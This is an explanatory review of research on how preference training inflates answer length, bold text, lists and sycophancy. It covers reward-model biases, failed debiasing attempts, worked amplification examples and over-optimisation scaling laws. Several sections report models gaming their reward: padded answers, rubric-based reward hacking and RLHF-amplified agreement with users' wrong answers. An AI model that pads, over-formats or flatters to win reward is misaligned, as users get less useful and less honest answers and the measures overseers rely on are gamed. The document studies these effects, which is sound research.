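Singhal and colleagues first tried changing PPO. They strengthened the KL penalty, left very long answers out of the updates, subtracted points for length, and rescaled the rewards in each batch to steady training. Some of these runs failed because the reward never rose. In the runs that worked, answers were still longer than the supervised model's, but nearly all were shorter than ordinary PPO's.

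The loss in judged quality varied by dataset. On Stack and RLCD, the judges preferred the modified policies to ordinary PPO in only 41% to 46% of comparisons. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the modified policy in 49% of comparisons. On WebGPT at least, the extra hundred or so tokens per answer had added little or nothing that the judges valued.

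Changing the data seemed more promising, since the reward models were the main source of the problem. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference. The results were inconsistent:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length, before → after balancing | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
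| Accuracy of the reward model, before → after | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Win rate of the new policy against ordinary PPO | not reported | 57% | 44% |

On WebGPT, a reward model that could no longer use length did barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed, although the data no longer favoured longer answers. The only clear success was on Stack, where the new policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the supervised model it started from, and still beat ordinary PPO. So a reward model can learn features other than length when the labels contain some that are easy to learn.

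Another approach added pairs in which the preferred answer responded to the prompt and the rejected one came from a different prompt. Although these pairs teach relevance and don't directly target length, they lowered the correlation on WebGPT to 0.35 without hurting accuracy. On RLCD, however, the resulting policy wrote even longer answers than ordinary PPO and lost to it. A third approach trained only on pairs where the reward model's confidence had been low, and it lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

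### Do stronger reward models have the same problem?

People still tend to vote for longer answers. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users compare chatbots that search the web, this tendency was clear, but less than half as strong for simple factual questions. Reward models have improved a great deal since 2023, partly because developers now curate their preference data, but studies disagree about how much length still influences them.

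In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model trained on the Skywork preference data, a widely used curated collection, still gave scores that correlated with length (0.533). Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the models they tested, four of which were trained on the same collection, chose the wordier version of an answer 60.1% of the time. But the wordier versions sometimes added information. In an example in their paper about the benefits of exercise, the longer text adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day.

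*PIKA* (2025) reports a weaker effect. For each of 5,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best of five answers. It picked the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where they could lengthen a solution without making it wrong. Each problem had a correct solution of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a padded version of the correct one of nearly 480. A reward model that scored only correctness would choose the correct solution equally often in either version. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but often chose the correct solution when it was padded. Several of the newer models were more likely to reject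 a correct solution when it was padded. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and trace it to training data curated to remove the preference for length.

They also measured the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt, much as Singhal and colleagues had done. Its absolute value averaged only 0.10 across the five models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The prompts and answers differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

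Even so, answers still grow when developers optimise against these reward models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model overcorrects, and it led a major leaderboard when they tested it. The average answer on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A low correlation with length on a fixed set of answers evidently doesn't guarantee that answers won't get longer during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes subtracting a penalty for long answers to offset the reward model's preference for them.

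Answers can also grow longer when the reward comes from a checklist rather than a reward model trained on preferences. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters as they satisfied more of the checklist items that asked for something to be present. This is a correlation, and the extra text may have been exactly what those items required.

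Li and colleagues' experiment also shows that a good reward model can produce the gain without longer answers. Ordinary training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers and raised its Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 90.6. When they repeated the training with a reward that shrank the longer an answer was compared with others to the same prompt, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens and the score reached 92.8. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 66.6 to 85.8 with ordinary training and to 85.9 with the length-adjusted reward, which produced answers 42% shorter. An LLM judge that favours length could have inflated the long answers' scores, but that can't explain Qwen3-8B's 15-point improvement at an unchanged length.

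Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found similar results using the same reward model but a different way of discouraging length. Averaged over three benchmarks, their method kept 102% of the improvement from ordinary training for Qwen3-4B and 98% for the larger GLM-4.7-Flash, with about 32% fewer tokens. Those counts include the models' hidden reasoning, so the visible answers may not have shrunk by as much. Two earlier methods kept only 68% to 76% of the improvement at similar lengths, so how developers reduce the token count matters a good deal.

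Most of the average improvement came from creative writing and difficult chat prompts, which an LLM judge scored. But GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Its score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with ordinary training, and to 39.0 with training that discouraged length.

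## Are bullet points, bold text and emojis rewarded in the same way?

Preference training can reward bullet points, bold text and emojis separately, and it doesn't reward them in the same way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested seven models that judge answers. Nearly all favoured bold text and most favoured lists, but emojis helped an answer with some models and hurt it with others. A penalty for long answers does little to discourage any of these features, because bold text and emojis add almost no length and bullet points can save words.

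Chatbots usually format text with Markdown, a simple markup that makes a phrase bold by putting two asterisks on each side of it. A person sees the phrase in bold, but a reward model or an LLM judge receives the text with the asterisks in it.

### Formatting in preferred and rejected answers

Zhang and colleagues first counted how often each feature appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of several large datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena had labelled one dataset, and GPT-4 had labelled two others: AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with GPT-4's own, and UltraFeedback, a training set. For each feature, the table gives the percentage of preferred answers that contain it, then the percentage of rejected answers that do.

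| Feature | Chatbot Arena (people) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.61 / 4.54 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 3.15 / 2.62 |
| List | 38.84 / 31.67 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 34.52 / 27.88 |
| Exclamation mark | 18.52 / 15.77 | 23.34 / 21.84 | 22.50 / 23.96 |
| Opening such as "Sure" | 7.30 / 6.45 | 10.08 / 9.11 | 10.94 / 11.73 |
| Emoji | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.08 / 1.00 |
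| Link | 1.20 / 1.08 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 3.17 / 2.32 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings, GPT-4 usually more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. The counts support the shared preferences better than they support the claim about emojis and links. In the Chatbot Arena data, emojis and exclamation marks were each about 18% more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, but emojis are so rare that this means roughly 360 answers against 310.

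As with length, the counts can't show that anyone chose an answer because of the feature. The stronger of the 258 models in AlpacaEval may have used more bold text. People and GPT-4 also judged different answers, so the strength of their preferences is hard to compare. GPT-4's labels differ a good deal between the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that formatting mattered less in UltraFeedback because GPT-4 had to score specific qualities there, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, before the scores were averaged into a verdict.

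### Taking one feature away

To separate formatting from everything that comes with it, Zhang and colleagues built counterfactual pairs. They had seven small open models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena, picked out answers with a particular feature, and removed it. This gave them 200 pairs for each feature, in which the two versions were supposed to be otherwise identical. They then calculated how often each judging model preferred the version with the feature:

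win rate = share of wins + ½ × share of ties

A model that ignores the feature should score about 50%. With 200 pairs, chance alone can easily move the result by several points.

GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 89.5% for bold text. It chose the bold version in 80% of pairs and called a tie in another 19%. For lists, the paper reports a win rate of about 76%, although its own breakdown of wins and ties gives 71%. GPT-4 Turbo called a tie in 53% of the list pairs, but when it did choose, it took the version with the list almost 95% of the time.

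The other models differed widely. The table gives win rates in percent for GPT-4 Turbo and five open models.

| Judging model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3) | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 |
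| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 |

Training a chatbot against Skywork-Critic would encourage emojis, while training it against FsfairX would discourage them. ArmoRM showed no preference for or against lists, possibly because it scores several qualities of an answer separately, but it preferred bold text almost every time. The seventh model, Zephyr, was the only one to prefer answers without bold text, with bold answers winning just 37.5% of the time.

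Some of these differences match the training data, but others don't. FsfairX was trained on 700,000 pairs in which emojis were slightly more common in rejected answers (0.61%) than in preferred ones (0.49%). Exclamation marks were also more common in rejected answers, and the model penalized both. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, where exclamation marks were slightly more common in rejected answers, but it preferred answers with exclamation marks 72% of the time.

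A high win rate shows that a model consistently favours a feature, but not by how much. Two reward scores are almost never equal, and a lead of a hundredth of a point counts as a full win. ArmoRM's 98% win rate for bold text could reflect a large bonus or a tiny one.

The bonus can be large enough to change which answer is preferred. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers correctly work out the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous answer until the researchers added bold text to the other one. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

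### Teaching a reward model to like formatting

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed pairs containing the feature under study from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. This model had almost no preference for or against lists and at most a mild preference for bold text. They then trained further reward models after adding a few counterfactual pairs that labelled the formatted version as better.

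| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold after adding bold pairs | Win rate for lists after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% was at most about 500 pairs. The preference for lists jumped after the first hundred or so pairs and then levelled off, while most of the increase for bold text came between 0.35% and 0.7%. When the researchers added bold and list pairs in equal numbers, the preference for bold text tended to dominate, so they used twice as many list pairs in their combined version. The resulting reward model preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80%.

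Such a small number of pairs probably works because the two versions in each pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can lower its loss on them only by scoring formatting higher. Nothing in the rest of the data contradicts this, because the researchers had removed the formatted answers. Ordinary preference data contain both good and bad answers with lists, so a few hundred natural pairs would probably have a weaker effect.

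### From the reward model to the answers

The next experiment used the reward model with both added preferences to train a version of Llama 3 8B. This version had only been through supervised fine-tuning and hardly ever used bold text. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on the same 60,000 prompts. Offline DPO took all its answers from the starting model. Iterative DPO ran in three rounds, each using fresh answers from the latest version of the model. PPO also scored fresh answers throughout training.

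| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 26.96% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The share of answers with bold text rose from about one in 270 to more than one in four under iterative DPO. Offline DPO changed the use of bold text much less. In iterative DPO, the policy keeps producing new answers, so the reward model can reward more and more bold text, while offline DPO uses only answers from a model that rarely used it.

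It is less clear how much of the increase came from the added pairs, because the researchers didn't run iterative DPO or PPO with the reward model trained without them. They did measure two existing models with the same starting point, whose reward models had no deliberately added formatting bias. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, and the one trained with PPO used it in 7.85%. Ordinary preference data can evidently have the same effect, though the size of the effect varies greatly.

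Zhang and colleagues included the unmodified reward model as a comparison when they applied offline DPO to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished chat model that already used a lot of formatting. Even with that reward model, the answers gained bold text and lists. The reward models with an added preference for bold text increased bold text further.

Best-of-n sampling had a milder effect. The same chat model wrote up to 256 answers to each prompt, and the reward model with both added preferences picked one. Going from 1 to 256 candidates raised the share of chosen answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Other differences between the candidates must usually have mattered more than bold text, even though this reward model preferred bold text in 83% of otherwise matched pairs. If bold text had decided the choice, almost every prompt with at least one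 bold candidate would have got a bold answer.

### Do people want lists too?

A model's preference for lists is a problem only if it is stronger than readers' own. Zhang and colleagues didn't show their counterfactual pairs to people, but Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people theirs. Those pairs tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

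The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. For each question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to reduce it. Three people compared the two rewrites, and the majority's choice counted as the human verdict. Paid participants made the comparisons for every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

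Averaged over the five features, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. For sycophancy it was 40.6%, even though the reward models and people chose the more agreeable version about equally often. This can happen because they may choose the agreeable version for different questions.

Structure was the exception, with reward models and people disagreeing on only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Two judges who each picked the structured version at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on about 19% of pairs, so the reward models did only a little better than chance, which doesn't show much skill at telling where a list is useful. But they don't seem to have exaggerated people's general liking for structure.

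The reward models made a different error with jargon, which they had not learned to penalize. They scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, close to an even split, while people preferred it only 20.9% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, which all four reward models had learned from. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers argue that reward models turn such imbalances into shortcuts. On their counterfactual pairs, extra length correlated at −0.09 with people's choices and at 0.67 with the reward models'.

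This evidence is only correlational, since the researchers didn't train a reward model on the same data with the imbalance removed. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with added pairs is better evidence that imbalanced data can cause such a preference. For structure, the imbalance may simply reflect what people like, because they favoured structured answers even more strongly in the counterfactual pairs than in the training data.

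Other evidence suggests that people care less about layout. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred Markdown only 57% of the time on average. Four of the LLM judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it in 53%.

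Neither human result is very secure. With only thirty pairs, 57% could mean anything from indifference to a clear preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their participants to pay close attention to both content and formatting, which may have made layout seem more important than it would to an ordinary reader. Also, where their appendix should give the instruction for removing structure, it repeats the sycophancy test's instruction to GPT-4o to remove language that agrees with the user. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers really used that instruction, some of the "unstructured" versions may still have contained lists.

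Soumik's results also show that a model can favour formatting without favouring length. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown over plain prose by 68 percentage points, but chose shorter answers slightly more often than padded ones. Llama 3.3 70B favoured Markdown by 40 points and longer answers by 44.

### What removing a list can isolate

Bold text is easy to test because deleting the asterisks leaves every word in place. Lists are harder to test because deleting only the bullets leaves a string of fragments. A judge that prefers the original may be rejecting those fragments, and might have liked good prose just as much. But turning the list into good prose means adding words such as "because" and "however", which can make the reasoning clearer, so the two versions would differ in more than layout.

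Rewriting an answer to add formatting can also change its content. Zhang and colleagues give a second example of formatting reversing GPT-4's verdict, in which the text is about the last word anyone will ever say. The formatted version has numbered items and bold text, but it omits a sentence about a scientist realising too late what has gone wrong. That loss makes GPT-4's preference for the formatted version more striking, but in other pairs an accidental change could create a preference that has nothing to do with formatting.

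Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to reduce this problem. To show why it helps, they tested a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made the opening consonant appear to raise the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions correctly shows that the vowel had no effect, because neither version has typos.

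Rewriting twice to correct for accidental changes assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change whether it adds or removes a feature, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on that feature. Typo correction fits the first assumption well. Lists probably don't, because a rewriter tends to drop linking words when it turns prose into a list and has to add them when it turns a list into prose. Rewriting twice would not remove that difference.

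The direction of the test also matters because, as Reber and colleagues point out, the effects of adding and removing lists need not be equal. Zhang and colleagues removed lists from answers that already had them, perhaps often because the question called for one. Adding lists to answers written as prose could give a different result. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests proposed explanations of a reward model's scores both ways, by adding a feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. With its best explainer for FsfairX, adding the feature raised the score in 65% of cases and removing it lowered the score in 59%, but both happened in only 48%. The features were of many kinds, not just formatting, so these figures don't measure the effect of lists specifically, but they show how often an explanation can pass a test in one direction and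 fail in the other.

Even a perfect counterfactual pair can't show whether formatting would outweigh a mistake, since both versions are equally correct. RM-Bench, a test of reward models that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes, uses correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In its hard comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. If a reward model picks the incorrect answer when both are detailed and only that one has Markdown, it may be following the formatting or may have missed the mistake. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations. They added formatting, or another irrelevant feature, to the worse answer and counted only pairs that the judge had got right before the change. They tested twelve biases in 18 judges, including seven reward models,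 and found that susceptibility varied considerably among judges.

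## How does a slight preference in the labels become a strong habit in the model?

The longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons in the WebGPT data, yet training on those comparisons increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. First, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher (with DPO, the policy learns this preference directly). Then optimisation moves the policy towards higher-scoring answers, and this can continue long after the extra length has stopped being useful to readers.

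### How the reward picks up length

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies the first stage in a simplified model, where an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Some features make the answer better, and others are spurious. In this model, DPO amounts to a logistic regression that predicts the winner of each preference pair from the differences between the two answers' features. A length bias appears if the regression gives length a positive weight.

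Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) summarize the two causes in *Selective Tie Learning*. First, preferred answers have more of the feature on average. The first training update changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between preferred and rejected answers, so if the preferred answers are longer, the weight on length increases immediately. Second, the feature correlates with real quality. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so training can give length some of the weight that belongs to thoroughness.

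For one measure of quality and one of length, the solution reduces to

weight on length ∝ V × (average length lead) − C × (average quality lead)

A lead is the amount by which preferred answers exceed rejected ones in quality or length. V is the average squared difference in quality within a pair, and C is the average product of the differences in quality and length. Moya and Semendinger prove that the weight on length is generally not zero if preferred and rejected answers differ in average length or if C is not zero.

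Subtracting the second term removes the part of the length lead that quality already explains. If V is 1, C is 0.5 and preferred answers lead by 0.2 on quality, then quality alone accounts for a length lead of 0.1. If the actual lead is exactly 0.1, length gets no weight. A larger lead gives it a positive weight, and with no lead, the model learns to penalise length.

If raters judged purely by quality and the model could measure quality perfectly, the two terms could cancel, but neither condition is likely to hold. Some raters take length as a sign of quality, which adds to the length lead. A reward model can also detect length far more easily than it can recognise a good argument, so it attributes too much of the lead to length and too little to quality. This would explain why Singhal and colleagues' reward models were confident mainly where they could apply the length rule. It also means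 that the problem can arise without mistaken labels, as Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) point out for both DPO and RLHF in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*.

Weaker models recognise less, so they should depend more on length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, when they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO. They measured how well an answer's length alone predicted the reward implied by each trained policy. Length predicted reward best for the smallest model, and for models of any size that stayed close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, falls back on simple features.

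Developers can remove the first cause by balancing the data so that preferred answers are no longer than rejected ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that this doesn't remove the effect of the correlation. If better answers tend to be longer, balanced data should even leave a slight penalty for length. Singhal and colleagues' balanced reward models for WebGPT and Stack fit this prediction, but their balanced model for RLCD still favoured length strongly.

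### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

Both causes are properties of the population that the preference pairs come from, so a larger sample has them too. Moya and colleagues divide the error of a deployed model into two parts. One comes from estimating the weights with limited data. Their bound on this part is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so four times as many labels about halve the bound. The other part comes from using weights that suit the training data in a situation where length relates to quality differently, and more labels don't change it.

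They tested this with invented hotel profiles. Price, distance and rating determined how good a hotel was, while features such as lobby size were only correlated with quality in the training data. A language model trained with DPO picked the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant features were no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. In a separate test with small neural networks, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew. The theory is exact only when the differences in score are small, but these experiments showed the same pattern beyond that range.

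A learned weight on length does little harm while length keeps its usual relation to quality. The researchers changed that relation themselves in the hotel experiment, but in preference training the second stage changes it, because the policy starts to write long answers whether or not the extra length adds anything. Other labels could correct the weight, such as labels on pairs of equally good answers that differ in length.

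### A worked example of amplification

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a reward model scores every answer as

reward = quality + 0.01 × number of tokens

If two answers are equally good and one is 20 tokens longer, the longer one scores 0.2 points higher and wins 55% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose also that the length and quality of the reference model's answers are independent and normally distributed. Length has a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and quality has a standard deviation of 0.3.

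Because the best policy reweights answers by exp(reward / β), a normal distribution keeps its spread and only its mean moves:

change in mean = coefficient × variance / β

With β = 0.25, the average length rises by 0.01 × 50² / 0.25 = 100 tokens, to 300, and average quality rises by 0.3² / 0.25 = 0.36 points. Half of the trained policy's answers are now longer than 300 tokens, compared with about one in 44 of the reference model's. The average reward rises by 1.36 points, of which 1.0 comes from length.

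The table shows what happens with other values of β and other spreads of quality.

| β | Standard deviation of quality | Extra tokens | Gain in quality | Length's share of the gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 25 | 0.09 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.36 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 250 | 0.90 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100 | 4.00 | 20% |

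A smaller β makes answers both longer and better, but doesn't change length's share. That share depends on how much each part of the reward varies among the reference model's answers. One standard deviation of length is worth 0.5 points (0.01 × 50), so length dominates whenever the standard deviation of quality is below 0.5. This can happen when a question is so easy that nearly all the answers are equally good, or when the answers differ greatly in quality but the reward model's scores don't reflect those differences, so optimisation can't use them.

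In the last three rows, answers grow by 100 tokens however much quality varies, because β is fixed. If developers instead fixed the KL divergence at its value in the original example, answers would grow by only about 52 tokens when quality has a standard deviation of 1, because the larger improvement in quality would use up more of the permitted divergence.

The same reasoning applies to any behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the best policy shows more of a behaviour than the reference model does exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with exp(reward / β) among the reference model's answers. When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, divided by β.

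They tested the prediction on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the prediction about direction, but the test covered selection among finished answers, not training.

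For a feature that is either present or absent, such as bold text, the effect of a bonus depends heavily on how often the reference model already uses it. A bonus of 0.2 points at β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of using bold text by about 2.2. This raises the share of answers with bold text from 50% to 69%, but from 1% to only about 2.2%.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that every additional token is worth the same 0.01 points and that length never lowers quality. Quality therefore keeps rising as β falls. Some of the optimization is wasted on length, but this doesn't make the answers worse, so the example shows only regressional Goodhart.

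Answers that are too long are less useful to readers. Suppose the ideal length is 200 tokens, and usefulness is quality minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from that length. An answer 100 tokens too long loses 0.2 points, and one 200 tokens too long loses 0.8.

| β | Extra tokens | Gain in reward | Gain in quality | Added cost of length | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
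| 0.5 | 50 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.05 | +0.13 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.20 | +0.16 |
| 0.125 | 200 | 2.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 | −0.08 |

The reward doubles from each row to the next. Usefulness peaks at a β of about 0.28, and when β has fallen to 0.125, the trained policy is less useful than the reference model. The reward model's scores don't show this decline because they contain no term for what makes the answers less useful.

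Normal distributions also make extreme values very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if errors in the reward are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are rare enough, weakening the KL penalty can bring unlimited gains in real quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are less rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the reference model. A reward model would have heavy-tailed errors if, for example, it gave enormous scores to a few very long, repetitive answers. Kwa and colleagues searched for such extremes in existing reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

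The example also assumes that length and quality are independent. If their correlation under the reference model were 0.3, answers would gain 118 tokens instead of 100. The extra 18 would come from selecting for quality, and would appear even if the reward model ignored length.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers have to judge a policy repeatedly during training to find where real improvement stops. Human judgements are too expensive for that, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

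They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of only about 2.4. Two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b must be fitted for each method and reward model. The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how strongly they erode. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, the score declines more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The invented example with a penalty for length follows the first formula exactly, with a = 0.22 and b = 0.07, although it describes ideal training under a KL penalty,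 not best-of-n sampling.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several, which normally makes a good fit weaker evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters began with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

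Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Developers therefore can't use the KL divergence at which one method peaks to decide when to stop another.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. They trained on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, using seven strengths of the KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With weak penalties, policies often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

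Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In an idealised model, they prove that the possible gain in quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. To make use of one more unit of KL divergence, developers need about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

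Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, and both fitted far better than M or the square root of M. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

This doesn't contradict the finding that more labels don't remove a spurious weight. The gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the labels contained random errors but did not differ systematically from what the researchers wanted, as labels from a rater biased towards length would.

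In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) show that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs poorly predicts how it will perform in training. They trained LLM judges to choose between short stories, some by reasoning before giving a verdict and others by answering immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on existing stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing policies, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched comparisons.

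One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a policy trained with an ordinary model with no special training as a judge had reached 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how the researchers had trained them, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge was also a model, and it agreed with Reddit readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Still, the result fits the account of length in the first stage. Training produces texts that weren't available when the test set was built, so a judge that ranks the test texts correctly may still misrank the new ones.

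### What happens to things the proxy omits

Raters' labels contain little information about the reader's time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the effects of such omissions in general. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources prevent them from all increasing indefinitely, and a machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of them.

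Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the optimisation could not yet have converged.

They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best balance gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others drop to zero, for a total of 14.1. A system that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being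 but little revenue may improve for a while before it gets worse.

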